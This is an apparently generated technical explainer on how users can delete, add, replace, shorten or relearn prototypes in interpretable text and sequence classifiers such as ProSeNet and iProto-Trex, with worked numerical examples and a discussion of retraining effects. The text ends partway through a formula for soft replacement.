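# Editing the prototypes of text and sequence classifiers

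## How prototype classifiers work and which parts a user can edit

A prototype classifier is a neural network that assigns an input to a class by measuring how closely the input resembles a small set of stored examples. For text, the examples are sentences or short reviews, while for other sequences they may be runs of entries in an event log, stretches of a patient's record or signals from a vehicle. The network stores each example as a vector, and a prototype is that vector together with the readable sequence tied to it. The explanation of a prediction is a short list of the prototypes closest to the input. For example, the network classifies a restaurant review as positive because it lies close to earlier reviews that count towards the positive class.

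People who know the subject can disagree with a classifier's choice of prototypes. In a classifier of restaurant reviews, for example, one prototype may be rambling, two may be near-duplicates, and another may have nothing to do with the restaurant's quality. Several systems let users delete a prototype or write a better one, then retrain part or all of the network with the change. The edit is easy to make, but its effect on the thousands of inputs that nobody examined is much harder to know and is the main open question about the technique.

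### One review through the model

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the general design these networks share. An encoder turns the input into a vector, the network compares that vector with each prototype, and a transparent function combines the results. In *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) report enough numbers to follow one example through their network, Proto-Trex (called iProto-Trex with its editing tools). Proto-Trex puts ten prototypes on top of a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained it on Yelp reviews and gave it the sentence "I really like the good food and kind service here."

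The encoder maps the sentence to a vector e, its embedding. The network then computes a similarity score between e and each prototype, a number that is higher the closer the two are. The final linear layer, or output layer, multiplies each score by a class weight, which is the learned number by which that prototype counts for a given class. For the positive class, these four prototypes contributed most:

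| Prototype (opening words) | Similarity score | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!!" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The contributions add up to 8.77, and the other six prototypes contribute their own terms to one class or the other. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the totals are 8.77 for positive and 3 for negative. The margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score, is 5.77, and the softmax gives the positive class a probability of 99.7 per cent.

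"Oliver Rocks!", in the top row, contributes more than any other prototype because its class weight is so large, even though it is the least similar of the four and the rest of that review mentions neither food nor service. Someone who judged the explanation by the texts alone would probably have ranked it last. A prototype's effect in the model depends on both its text and its class weight, and users do not normally write the class weight.

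ProSeNet, the sequence classifier that Yao Ming, Panpan Xu, Huamin Qu and Liu Ren presented in 2019, follows the same steps with a different similarity score. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. For an embedding e and prototypes p_1 to p_k, the rule is

a_i = exp(−‖e − p_i‖²), z = Wa,

where a_i is the similarity score for prototype i, a is the list of all k scores, W is the matrix of class weights and z holds one score per class. A softmax over z gives the probabilities. The similarity score is 1 when the input and the prototype have the same embedding, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. ProSeNet keeps every entry of W non-negative, so resemblance to a prototype can raise a class's score and never lower it. An explanation therefore never has to take the awkward form "negative, because it resembles this positive review".

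Proto-Trex's default is cosine similarity, e·p_i / (‖e‖‖p_i‖), which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. When both vectors have length 1, it is closely related to ProSeNet's exponential score, since ‖e − p_i‖² = 2 − 2cos(e, p_i). A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a ProSeNet score of 0.82, and a cosine of 0.52 to a score of 0.38, so the exponential slightly widens the gap between near and far prototypes. The gap can be much larger when the vectors' lengths aren't fixed. At a distance of 3, the exponential score is about 0.0001, and the prototype has almost no effect on the prediction.

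Cosine similarity has no comparable cut-off. Friedrich and colleagues remark that any two clearly negative prototypes in their restaurant model have a similarity above 0.5. If the same holds for ordinary negative reviews, each negative prototype contributes to the score of nearly every such review, and editing one prototype could change all those scores. Accuracy figures don't show this effect. On Yelp, cosine similarity was less than one percentage point more accurate than a plain distance measure with each of the five encoders the team compared.

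### From a vector to something readable

During training, gradient descent adjusts each prototype, which is a vector, to reduce the loss. The resulting vector need not match the encoding of any sentence. Text is discrete, so changing a word moves a sentence's encoding in a jump, and the encodings of all sentences are scattered points that leave most of the high-dimensional space empty. The encoder only maps text to vectors, so it can't convert a prototype back into text.

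Oscar Li, Hao Liu, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin brought prototypes into deep networks in roughly their present form in a 2018 paper. Working with images, they trained a decoder alongside the encoder and used it to draw each prototype as a picture. For sequences, ProSeNet uses projection instead. Every few passes through the training data, it finds the training sequence whose embedding is nearest to each prototype and moves the prototype onto that embedding. That sequence then serves as the prototype's text, and it is accurate because encoding it gives exactly the vector that the network uses.

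Projection replaces a learned vector with the vector of the nearest real sentence, which may work less well as a prototype, so Friedrich and colleagues fine-tune the output layer afterwards. They found projection unsuitable for prototypes made of a few words rather than whole sentences, and don't use it there. For these shorter prototypes, the user sees the nearest training phrase, but the network still computes with the unprojected vector. Anyone who edits such a prototype is therefore working from an approximate label.

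### What a user can change

Two features of this design make editing possible. The first is that the class score is a sum, so anybody can calculate by hand how deleting a prototype will change the score before touching the model, which they can't do for a weight inside a transformer. In the Yelp example, deleting "Oliver Rocks!" and changing nothing else lowers the positive score by 4.20. If we assume a negative total of 3, the margin falls from 5.77 to 1.57 and the probability of the positive class falls from 99.7 to about 83 per cent. Deleting "Incredibly delicious!!!" as well lowers the margin to −0.98, which flips the prediction to negative.

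The encoder also accepts any sequence, so a user can type a sentence that isn't in the training data and immediately use its embedding as a prototype.

Some prototype networks are not additive. Hong, Wang and Baek's *ProtoryNet* (2020) matches each sentence of a text with its most similar prototype and passes the resulting sequence of proximities to a recurrent network, which responds to their order. This tracks how a review develops better than a sum does, but no prototype has its own term, so subtraction no longer gives the effect of deleting a prototype.

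The operations on offer in ProSeNet, its companion ProtoSteer and iProto-Trex come down to five:

- Delete a prototype. Its similarity score and class weights go with it. The usual reason is redundancy.
- Add a prototype. The user supplies a sequence and the encoder supplies the vector, but the class weights for it have yet to be learned.
- Replace a prototype, which amounts to a deletion followed by an addition. In ProtoSteer the change can be as small as one event added to a sequence or taken out of it.
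- Shorten a prototype to its essential words. iProto-Trex checks that the short version stays close to the original, by default with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- Ask for a prototype to be relearned. The user expresses dissatisfaction and supplies no text. The prototypes that the user likes stay frozen while training finds another for the vacant place, starting either afresh or from the old position.

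Friedrich and colleagues sort these edits by how much the user has to know. To replace a prototype, a user needs a good idea of what belongs there, but to ask for relearning they only need a sense that the current one is poor. For users in between, they added a soft replacement. A hard edit deletes a prototype or fixes it to the user's sequence. A soft edit adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls the prototype towards the user's suggestion, but training still determines its final position.

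Users of these systems do not edit the encoder by hand. They can see the class weights, but training sets them. So a user decides which prototypes the model uses, but has much less control over how strongly each one counts or which inputs the encoder places near it.

### Two reasons for making an edit

Users may edit a prototype because it is long or clumsy and they want a clearer explanation with the same predictions. They may also edit one to change the predictions, because they believe the model is wrong about some kind of input. The literature often treats these two kinds of editing as one activity. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, recommend interaction both to improve explanations and to catch models that reach correct answers through accidental cues.

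An edit meant to improve an explanation should leave the model's behavior largely unchanged, while an edit meant to correct the model should change it. In one demonstration, the team replaced a rambling complaint about customer service with "They offer a bad service." Accuracy on Yelp went from 93.64 to 93.79 per cent. This is a good result if the aim was to improve the explanation, since the text became clearer without reducing accuracy. If the aim was to correct how the model treats service complaints, the same figures would suggest that the edit had little effect. Even for the first aim they are weak evidence, because accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one group of reviews to another.

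An edit made for readability can also change the model's reasons. The same paper shows the four largest contributions to the "good food and kind service" review again after interaction, with two of the prototypes shortened. "Incredibly delicious!!!" kept its wording and its similarity score of 0.84, but its class weight rose from 3.04 to 5.02. "Oliver Rocks!", formerly the largest contributor, dropped out of the top four. The sum of the top four contributions changed little, from 8.77 to 8.30, but the weight behind it moved to other prototypes. The comparison does not separate the effect of the shorter texts from that of the training that followed.

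Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning in 2019 in the hope of serving both aims together. In this framework, the model explains each prediction, the user corrects the explanation if it is wrong, and the correction is used in further training. Most versions apply the correction indirectly, by adding a term to the training loss that penalises reliance on the wrong part of the input. Friedrich and colleagues argue that prototype networks suit the framework better, because the explanation is itself a component of the model and the user can change it directly. The user can indeed change that component, but whether the predictions change accordingly depends on the class weights and, if the encoder is retrained, on the encoder too.

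### Where the idea came from

Prototype editing is older than its use in deep networks. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) is a statistical model that sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by one real observation, the prototype, and the few features that matter most for it. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) made the model interactive in *iBCM*. Users could promote any item to be the prototype of a cluster and mark features as important or unimportant. They also stated whether they were "somewhat confident" or "very confident".

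The algorithm handled feedback according to the user's stated confidence. If a user was very confident about a feature, the algorithm set the feature's status to the user's value and re-estimated only the assignment of items to clusters. If the user was somewhat confident, it raised the prior probability that the feature was important, then inferred the feature's status from the data. When the result contradicted the feedback, the interface displayed a message pointing out the disagreement and inviting the user to repeat the feedback with high confidence. The algorithm thus distinguished between hard and soft edits six years before iProto-Trex.

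The Interactive Bayesian Case Model groups items and does not predict labels, which limits how much of it carries over to classifiers. For their user experiment, Kim and colleagues built datasets that could be grouped in several equally likely ways, so the user's preference could decide between them, and they measured success by agreement with that preference. A classifier has to match labels, so user satisfaction alone can't show whether an edit was good, because an edit the user likes can make the classifier worse.

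Li and colleagues built prototype networks for images in 2018. ProSeNet applied the approach to sequences in 2019 and included editing from the start. In the same year, Ming, Xu and others built *ProtoSteer*, a visual interface to ProSeNet that let domain experts inspect and revise prototypes without going through a model developer. The interface shows each prototype with its class weights and a summary of the predictions on the inputs nearest to it. In 2021, iProto-Trex applied the approach to pretrained transformers and added shortening and soft replacement of prototypes.

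### Text prototype networks since 2025

Newer text classifiers have mostly aimed for finer-grained explanations. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) matches each prototype with a span inside the input, so a film review can resemble one prototype in its praise of the acting and another in its complaint about the effects. The classifier still computes a weighted sum, using a logistic regression on the cosine similarities with one weight per prototype. The weights can be negative here, which with two classes means that the prototype counts for the other class. *ProtoLens* reports 90.3 per cent accuracy on the IMDB film reviews, against 86.3 for ProSeNet.

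Wei and Zhu change projection by moving each prototype towards the average of its three nearest sentences in a pool of representative training sentences. The prototype then stands for a small group of texts and need not match any of them exactly. They describe no step in which a user edits the prototypes. The sum would allow one, but if this alignment stayed on during retraining, it would pull a user's sentence back towards the training data.

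Prototypes are also used in models that generate text. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in which a few active prototypes contribute additively to the score of every possible next word. They deliberately dropped hard projection, arguing that a prototype should stand for a cluster of contexts because one context allows many continuations. They report that turning down a prototype can suppress an unwanted behaviour without fine-tuning. However, a residual term carries whatever the prototypes leave unexplained, and editing a prototype does not directly change that term. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports that erasing one prototype by re-initialising it changed how the model handled female-coded words, while doing the same to an unrelated prototype had negligible effect. In both papers, researchers intervened on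 a language model, which is quite different from a user rewriting a classifier's prototype.

Work on user edits has continued more actively for image classifiers than for text classifiers. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a method for removing or requiring prototypes without retraining the network, and cites two earlier systems that use human feedback to retrain theirs. For text classifiers, the most detailed accounts of people editing prototypes still appear to be those from 2019 and 2021.

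## Choosing which prototypes to edit

Reading prototypes one by one is an unreliable way to find the faulty ones, because a clumsy sentence may work well as a prototype while a clear one may be close to inputs that the model gets wrong. *ProtoSteer* was designed to help with this search, and its design was later patented. Patent Leaderboard dates the patent to 29 November 2022 and lists Furui Cheng, Panpan Xu, Liu Ren, Yao Ming and Huamin Qu as inventors. The patent describes each part of the interface, though the version that experts tried may have differed in detail.

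*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the interface's four linked views: a list of all the prototypes, a closer look at the sequences around one of them, a plot of the encoder's internal states, and an editor.

### What the list shows

Each row of the list shows one prototype as a line of boxes, one per word or log event. A small bar at the bottom of each box shows how important that word or event is. The prototype's class weights appear next to the boxes, followed by a summary of its neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other prototype.

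The summary is a horizontal bar. Its length shows the number of inputs in the neighbourhood, and its colours show the classes the model predicted for them. Solid blocks are correct predictions and patterned blocks are errors. Suppose one prototype has 300 reviews in its neighbourhood and the model gets 45 of them wrong. Its error rate is 15 per cent, well above the model's overall rate of 6 per cent. Another prototype might have 12 reviews and 3 errors. It ranks worse when the user sorts the list by accuracy, because its error rate is 25 per cent, but there is far less to gain from fixing it.

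The bar and the class weights can suggest different prototypes to edit. Suppose a negative review lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from prototype A and 1.5 from prototype B, so it belongs to A's neighbourhood. ProSeNet's rule gives similarity scores of 0.61 for A and 0.22 for B. If A's weight for the negative class is 1 and B's weight for the positive class is 6, A adds 0.61 to the negative score and B adds 1.34 to the positive score. With no other prototype nearby, the model wrongly predicts positive. The error appears in A's bar, although B caused it. A user who deleted A because of this error would remove the only term that favoured the right answer.

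A high error rate in a prototype's neighbourhood is a reason to examine the errors one by one. The prototypes' contributions to each wrong prediction are a better indication of which prototype caused it than the neighbourhood's error rate.

### Finding duplicates

By default, the software clusters the prototypes by the distances between their vectors and uses the clusters to order the list, so near-duplicates tend to end up in adjacent rows. A user can also select a prototype and see only those most similar to it (ten, in one version), or name an event, such as a fault code, and see only the prototypes that contain it.

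Deleting a duplicate prototype is harmless if its class weights are added to those of the prototype that remains. Two prototypes with the same embedding have the same similarity score a for any given input. Together they contribute (w_1 + w_2)a to a class, where w_1 and w_2 are their weights for that class, so a single prototype with the weight w_1 + w_2 would contribute the same amount. If the second prototype is deleted without transferring its weight, the class loses w_2a on every input, and the training that follows the edit has to compensate.

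Near-duplicate prototypes also make the bars misleading, because they split one neighbourhood between them. A neighbourhood of 400 reviews may appear as two prototypes with 200 each, and a user looking for the most important prototypes could overlook both.

The plot of encoder states is another way to spot redundant prototypes. ProSeNet's recurrent encoder updates a vector, called the hidden state, with each element of a sequence. The plot draws these states as points on a plane and joins the points of each prototype into a path. A long jump usually marks an important event. In "The food was good but the waiter was rude", for instance, one would expect a jump at "rude". Contour lines behind the paths show where the hidden states of each prototype's neighbourhood lie, and heavily overlapping contours suggest that two prototypes are redundant.

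This plot is less reliable than the distances behind it, because projecting hidden states from many dimensions to two can put distant points side by side. Projecting every state of thousands of sequences would also be slow, so the software fits the projection to the prototypes' hidden states and then applies it to the rest. As a result, inputs that resemble no prototype may appear in a misleading position. It is safer to check that the similarity filter also lists two prototypes as close before deleting one because their contours overlap.

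### Delete or replace

Ming and colleagues used a rule to decide what to do with suspicious review prototypes in ProSeNet. They deleted a prototype if the reviews nearest to it disagreed in sentiment, and replaced it with a more typical one if those reviews agreed but the prototype represented them badly.

An invented example is the prototype "We had the lamb and then went on to the bar next door." Of the 200 reviews in its neighbourhood, 106 are positive and 94 negative. Its class weights are 0.9 for positive and 0.7 for negative, so a review with a similarity score of 0.8 adds 0.72 to the positive class and 0.56 to the negative. This shifts the margin by only 0.16, which is very little. The prototype is useless as an explanation because resembling it is no reason to expect one class over the other. A better-written sentence with the same embedding would match the same mixture of reviews,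 so under the rule this prototype should be deleted.

Deleting the prototype removes the bad explanation but doesn't separate the reviews. The encoder still places 106 positive and 94 negative reviews close together, and each now matches its next nearest prototype.

The other half of the rule applies to a prototype such as "Came on a Tuesday with my cousin, parked round the back, lovely people." Its neighbours include "The staff were so welcoming" and "Our waitress was a delight", and nearly all of them are positive. The neighbours form a sensible group, but the prototype represents them poorly, so the editor replaces it with "Friendly, welcoming staff."

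The new sentence is clearly better for the reader, but it may be worse for the model, because its embedding can lie further from the neighbours than the old one did. If the squared distance to a typical neighbour rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the similarity score falls from 0.67 to 0.50. With a class weight of 4, that neighbour's positive score falls by about 0.7. An editor with several clear sentences to choose from should probably prefer the one whose embedding is closest to the neighbours on average.

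The rule sets no threshold for disagreement, so the editor has to decide whether a split of 170 to 30 counts, though 106 to 94 clearly does. The result also depends on how many neighbours the editor reads. If 80 per cent of a neighbourhood is positive and the editor reads five reviews from it at random, all five will be positive about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Editors usually read the nearest reviews instead, and these may well agree more than the neighbourhood as a whole. With two classes, the editor can avoid this problem by using the bar in the list to work out the true split for the whole neighbourhood, because a wrong positive prediction must be a negative review.

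Whether a prototype represents its neighbours badly is even more subjective. One editor may think the reviews above are about friendly staff, while another may think they are about feeling at home and write a different sentence, which would have a different embedding.

The rule does not fit some prototypes. A duplicate can represent its neighbours well, and those neighbours can agree with each other. A prototype may also have a mixed neighbourhood only because every input is assigned to its nearest prototype, however distant, and this one is the nearest to some scattered, unusual inputs. Deleting it would leave those inputs with a prototype even further away, so it is better to add a prototype that covers them.

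### Searching for a replacement

The user can write the replacement prototype or search the stored data for one. Search is probably more useful for event logs than for reviews, because most people can write a believable review but even an engineer may struggle to invent a believable sequence of fault codes.

*ProtoSteer* has two kinds of search. Exact matching scores each stored sequence s′ against the user's query s by the formula

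len(LCS(s′, s)) / len(s),

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of elements that appears in both sequences in the same order. Other elements may come in between. For the query "food was good", which has three words, three possible results score as follows:

| Stored sequence | Longest common subsequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "the food was not good" | "food was good" | 3/3 = 1.00 |
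| "food was really tasty" | "food was" | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| "good food" | "good" or "food" | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The top result means the opposite of the query, because the formula allows gaps between the query's words and "not" falls in one. The shortest and most quotable result comes last because its words are in the wrong order. The formula suits event logs better, where order often matters and unrelated events routinely come between the ones of interest. But it divides only by the query's length, so a log of several hundred events that happens to include the query scores as high as a log that contains only the query, which doesn't help someone who wants a concise prototype.

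Soft matching finds sequences that use different words from the query. For example, a query for "food was good" could find "the meals are delicious". The software encodes the training data's most frequent n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive elements such as "really tasty food". It then compares these embeddings with the query's and returns the sequences that contain the matching n-grams. Users can combine the two kinds of search.

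However, the encoder learns similarity from class labels, so it may place "tasty food" close to "friendly waiter" simply because both predict a positive review. The search also matches only a fragment of a sequence, and the embedding of the whole sequence could lie far from the query. For example, a review that contains "really tasty food" may go on to complain about the bill. Whichever search finds a candidate, the user still has to encode the entire sequence and check which inputs would match it.

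### Edit history and the comparison view

The interface colours edited prototypes by type of edit, much as a version-control tool marks changes in code. When the user commits the edits, the system fine-tunes the model and records the round in a graph of past versions. It also supports undo and redo, and can keep snapshots of the model. Snapshots are necessary because fine-tuning may change the class weights of every other prototype, so putting a deleted sequence back would not restore the old model.

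The user can compare the updated model with any earlier point in the graph. The comparison shows how each prototype's neighbourhood has changed. The designers chose this over comparing parameters directly because thousands of slightly different numbers are hard to interpret. After deleting the prototype about the lamb, for example, the user might see that 120 of its 200 reviews had moved to a prototype about slow service and 80 to one about good value. If few of the 120 had anything to do with service, that would be a reason to undo the edit.

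This view is the closest thing in the interface to a measure of an edit's reach, but a change of neighbourhood isn't always a change of prediction. A review can move from one positive prototype to another and remain positive, or stay where it was and change class because a class weight has changed. The totals in the bars don't show how many predictions changed either. If a neighbourhood contains the same 100 reviews before and after an edit, with 10 errors each time, anywhere from 0 to 20 predictions could have changed, with 20 meaning that the model corrected all 10 old errors and made 10 new ones.

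*ProtoExplorer* (2023), a later tool for detecting deepfake videos, focuses its comparison on overall performance. Its prototypes are runs of ten consecutive images from genuine or manipulated videos, and a user can delete several at once. The tool then compares the new model with the current one on a range of measures. It also shows a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. The matrix makes it easy to see whether an edit has, for example, led to more false alarms, which a user of the older interface would have to work out from many separate bars. However, an edit that fixes some errors and introduces as many new ones can still leave the totals unchanged.

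### How well the inspection worked for experts

*ProtoSteer* reports case studies and expert interviews in sentiment analysis of text and diagnosis from vehicle fault logs. The fault logs are the more demanding test of the basic idea, because only someone who knows the vehicles can say whether a sequence of fault codes makes sense as a typical case. Anyone, including the crowd workers in a separate study of ProSeNet, can tell that a restaurant review is rambling.

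According to the paper's abstract, involving domain users can produce "more interpretable models with concise prototypes while retaining similar accuracy". The abstract does not report how many experts took part, which edits they made or what the accuracy was before and after. It supports the fairly modest claim that experts in two fields used the system to get shorter prototypes without a large loss of accuracy. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* describes the retraining as "for performance gain", which goes further than the abstract.

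The result also provides little evidence about whether the experts chose the right prototypes. To test this, a second group could make the same number of edits to prototypes picked at random, or to those with the lowest neighbourhood accuracy. If the experts' own choices led to no better models than these, the plots and sorting options would add little beyond convenience. No such comparison appears in the abstract.

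### Faults that inspection can miss

A prototype can read well and still have negative reviews in its neighbourhood. Few users would question "Great food and lovely staff" as a positive example, but its neighbourhood may include many reviews that begin with praise for the food and end with a complaint about food poisoning. The bar shows this and the prototype's text does not, so users will only notice the problem if they check the prototypes that look fine as well as the ones that look odd.

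Faults that involve many prototypes are much harder to find. Suppose the encoder has learned a spurious association between exclamation marks and positive reviews. It places any review with exclamation marks slightly closer to all five positive prototypes, which raises each similarity score by 0.05. If each prototype has a class weight of 3, the positive score rises by 0.15 per prototype, or 0.75 in total. That is enough to make the classifier label a negative review with a margin of 0.5 as positive. Yet none of the five prototypes is a bad example of a positive review, and they may contain no exclamation marks. Deleting one would remove only a fifth of the effect, along with that prototype's legitimate contribution to the scores of all other reviews.

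Sorting by accuracy wouldn't help much either. If the pattern causes 100 errors, spread evenly across five neighbourhoods of 400 reviews each, every neighbourhood's error rate rises by 5 percentage points and their order relative to one another doesn't change. The filter by event searches the prototypes, so it returns nothing if none of them contains an exclamation mark. To find the pattern, the user would have to suspect it already and compare the error rates of negative reviews with and without exclamation marks.

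An editor can also start from the errors and work back to the prototypes. Ley and colleagues do something similar with their prototype language models. They calibrate linear controllers that act on the prototypes, which can raise accuracy on downstream tasks by roughly three points, and they trace the corrections back to neighbourhoods in the training data. In principle, a method like this could attribute one fault to several prototypes at once, which row-by-row inspection can't do. For a text classifier, it would need labelled examples in which the fault leads to errors, and someone would still have to decide whether the prototypes it identified were bad or were good but had the wrong class weights.

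## Making the edit and retraining the model

The model needs some retraining after a user edits its prototypes. ProSeNet retrains the encoder and the output layer together around the user's sequences. iProto-Trex leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains only the output layer after a user deletes, adds or replaces a prototype.

### Fine-tuning ProSeNet around fixed sequences

When the user commits a set of edits, the result is a list of sequences, seq_1 to seq_k, some of them new and the rest carried over. If r is the encoder, fine-tuning repeats four steps:

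1. Encode each sequence on the list, which gives the prototypes p_i = r(seq_i).
2. Run a batch of labelled training sequences through the model and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the encoder and the class weights to reduce the loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the adjusted encoder.

During fine-tuning, the prototype sequences stay fixed and their vectors change with the encoder, so Ming and colleagues skip projection. Projection would have no effect on a prototype that is already a training sequence, and it would replace a sentence the user wrote with one from the training data.

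Step 1 has to be part of the loop because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the encoder maps "Friendly, welcoming staff" to the point (1, 0) at the start and to (0.8, 0.5) after some training. If the prototype stayed at (1, 0), its vector would no longer match the sentence shown on the screen. The squared distance between the two would be 0.29, and their similarity score would be 0.75 instead of 1.

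The same rule applies to unedited prototypes. Their texts stay the same throughout fine-tuning, but their vectors move, so the inputs near a prototype can change even though its text hasn't.

Retraining the encoder lets the model adapt to the user's wording. In the earlier example, "Friendly, welcoming staff" was further from a typical neighbour than the rambling prototype it replaced had been. Fine-tuning can bring the new prototype and that neighbour closer together, restoring the similarity score without changing any class weight. But the same encoder processes every input, so an adjustment that helps reviews about staff can shift the embeddings of unrelated reviews.

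### Refitting iProto-Trex's output layer

Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models*, which is the iProto-Trex paper under an earlier title, minimise the training loss over the prototypes and class weights only. The pretrained transformer that serves as the encoder never changes. Users can make edits once training has finished, or pause it partway to make them. A hard edit takes three steps:

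1. Delete the old prototype's vector, or encode the user's sentence and insert the result as a prototype, or do both.
2. Hold the encoder and all the prototypes fixed.
3. Retrain the output layer on the training data, so that the class weights suit the new set of prototypes.

Step 3 takes very little computation. A review's similarity scores depend only on the encoder and the prototypes, and neither changes in this step, so the software could calculate the scores once and store them. With ten prototypes and two classes, there are only 20 class weights to fit. The Yelp training set has at most 140,000 reviews, so there would be at most 1.4 million scores to store, few enough for an ordinary laptop.

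The fitting problem is also convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the best solution. Given enough steps, training reaches the lowest possible loss for that set of prototypes, whatever class weights it starts from. Fine-tuning ProSeNet does not guarantee this, because its loss is not convex in the encoder's parameters, and two runs with the same edit may produce different models.

In one of the paper's examples, refitting raised the class weights of prototypes that nobody had edited. The input is a mild complaint that staff are available but have limited knowledge. The prototype that begins "They sat us 30 minutes late" had a similarity score of 0.38 both before and after interaction, but its class weight rose from 2.61 to 4.17, which raised its contribution from 1.00 to 1.58. Another unedited prototype, "This place is horrible", kept its similarity score of 0.36 while its weight rose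 from 2.02 to 3.01.

The table compares the two procedures. Its last column covers the case in which an iProto-Trex user asks for a prototype to be relearned.

| Part of the model | ProSeNet, after any edit | iProto-Trex, after a hard edit | iProto-Trex, relearning a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Free | Fixed | Fixed |
| Text of the edited prototype | Fixed | Fixed | Free |
| Vector of the edited prototype | Follows the encoder | Fixed | Free |
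| Texts of the other prototypes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed if the user froze them |
| Vectors of the other prototypes | Follow the encoder | Fixed | Fixed if the user froze them |
| Class weights | Free, but not negative | Free, but not negative | Free, but not negative |

### Training sets the class weight

A user who adds the prototype "The food is good" to a review classifier normally means that this sentence indicates a positive review. Ming and colleagues describe keeping the user's sequence fixed when ProSeNet is retrained, but they mention no constraint on its class weight, so the training data determine which class the sentence supports and how strongly.

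The rule for adjusting a class weight shows what this depends on. Let W_ci be the weight that connects prototype i to class c. To reduce the classification error, gradient descent changes W_ci in proportion to the average over the training inputs of

a_i (y_c − P_c),

where a_i is the input's similarity score with the prototype, y_c is 1 if the input belongs to class c and 0 if it doesn't, and P_c is the probability that the model currently gives to that class. The weight grows if inputs near the prototype belong to class c and the model is underestimating their probability. It has little reason to grow if the model already classifies them well.

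Suppose that 5 per cent of the training reviews have a similarity score of 0.8 with "The food is good", that the rest score near zero, and that other prototypes already give those 5 per cent a 99 per cent probability of being positive. The average is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0004. Proto-Trex's loss includes an L1 penalty, which pushes every class weight towards zero at a constant rate. Its coefficient is 0.001, which is larger than 0.0004, so the new prototype's weight shrinks towards zero. The user would still see the sentence in the list, but it would have almost no effect on any prediction. ProSeNet also penalises large class weights, to keep explanations short.

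Retraining can also link the sentence to the wrong class. Many disappointed customers write that the food was good but the service was slow. Suppose 400 positive and 600 negative reviews have a similarity score of 1 with the new prototype, and no other prototype is close to them. Without an L1 penalty, the best fit sets the prototype's positive class weight minus its negative class weight to ln(400/600), or −0.41. The user's example of a good review would then count slightly towards the negative class.

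A developer could add the missing half as a constraint by holding the prototype's negative weight at zero and keeping its positive weight above some minimum. In iProto-Trex, this would ensure that the sentence contributes to predictions, since the similarity scores can't change after a hard edit. In ProSeNet, training could still make the constraint ineffective by changing the encoder so that other reviews move away from the sentence. At a distance of 3, even a class weight of 5 adds only about 0.0006 to the score.

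iProto-Trex does assign prototypes to classes. A setting called the class mask gives each class the same number of prototypes, so a model with ten prototypes and two classes has five for each. Schramowski and colleagues suggest changing this balance if the data are unbalanced or one class takes more varied forms. Two terms in the training loss enforce the assignment. The clustering term draws a prototype towards training examples of its own class, and the separation term keeps it away from examples of other classes.

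Both terms affect the prototypes' positions but not the class weights. They work well enough for a prototype that training is still moving, because it ends up among examples of its assigned class and should then get a weight for that class. After a hard edit, however, the prototype and the encoder are both fixed, so the two terms have no effect on the user's sentence. Its assigned class then has no influence on its weight, which is learned from the data, as in ProSeNet.

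This may not matter for an unambiguous sentence. In the complaint about limited staff knowledge, the user's prototype "They offer a bad service" was the largest contributor, with a similarity score of 0.50 and a weight of 3.25 for the negative class. Few positive reviews resemble that sentence. "The food is good" is a riskier choice because people write it in both positive and negative reviews.

### Relearning and shortening a prototype

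iProto-Trex offers two ways to relearn a prototype when the user has no replacement in mind. Re-initialising starts afresh, which suits a prototype that misses the point altogether. Fine-tuning starts from the present position and suits one that needs only a small change.

The user's dissatisfaction affects the training only by allowing the prototype to move. The loss rewards accuracy, spreads the prototypes out so that they cover the training examples without duplicating one another, and includes the clustering, separation and L1 terms. It has no term for length or clarity, and nothing in it moves the prototype away from the text the user rejected.

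In the paper's restaurant example, the user objected to a rambling 25-word complaint about customer service and "safety features". Re-initialising and fine-tuning both led to the same replacement, which begins "Terrible delivery service. People are mean" and goes on to the portions and the prices. The replacement makes more sense, but at 33 words it is longer than the original. A user who mainly wanted a shorter prototype would have to ask for that separately.

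iProto-Trex's shortening operation, called pruning, works only on prototypes made of whole sentences. In the published examples, it cuts off whatever goes beyond two sentences or 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), subject to the cosine threshold of 0.8, which the user can change.

The results are shorter but not always tidier. One positive prototype now stops at "The sushi is so fresh and the flavors are", and the rambling complaint kept its puzzling reference to safety features because the reference came near the beginning. Two of the ten restaurant prototypes stayed at full length because cutting them would have changed their sentiment too much.

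A threshold of 0.8 is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of up to 37 degrees between the old and new embeddings. A review with a similarity score of 0.90 to the original prototype is 26 degrees away from it, so in the worst case it ends up 63 degrees from the pruned version, with a score of 0.46. Most reviews will probably change much less, because the worst case requires the prototype's embedding to move directly away from the review's. Still, the check only compares the two versions of the prototype, so a user who wants the model's behaviour to stay the same should set a higher threshold or compare the scores of actual reviews before and after the edit.

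### Soft replacement and the certainty value

In a soft replacement, the user suggests a sentence and chooses a certainty value c between 0 and 1, where 1 means very certain. If p_old is the old prototype and p_new is the embedding of the suggestion, the paper gives the added loss term for a single prototype as

λ₆ · max(sim(p_old, p_new), c),

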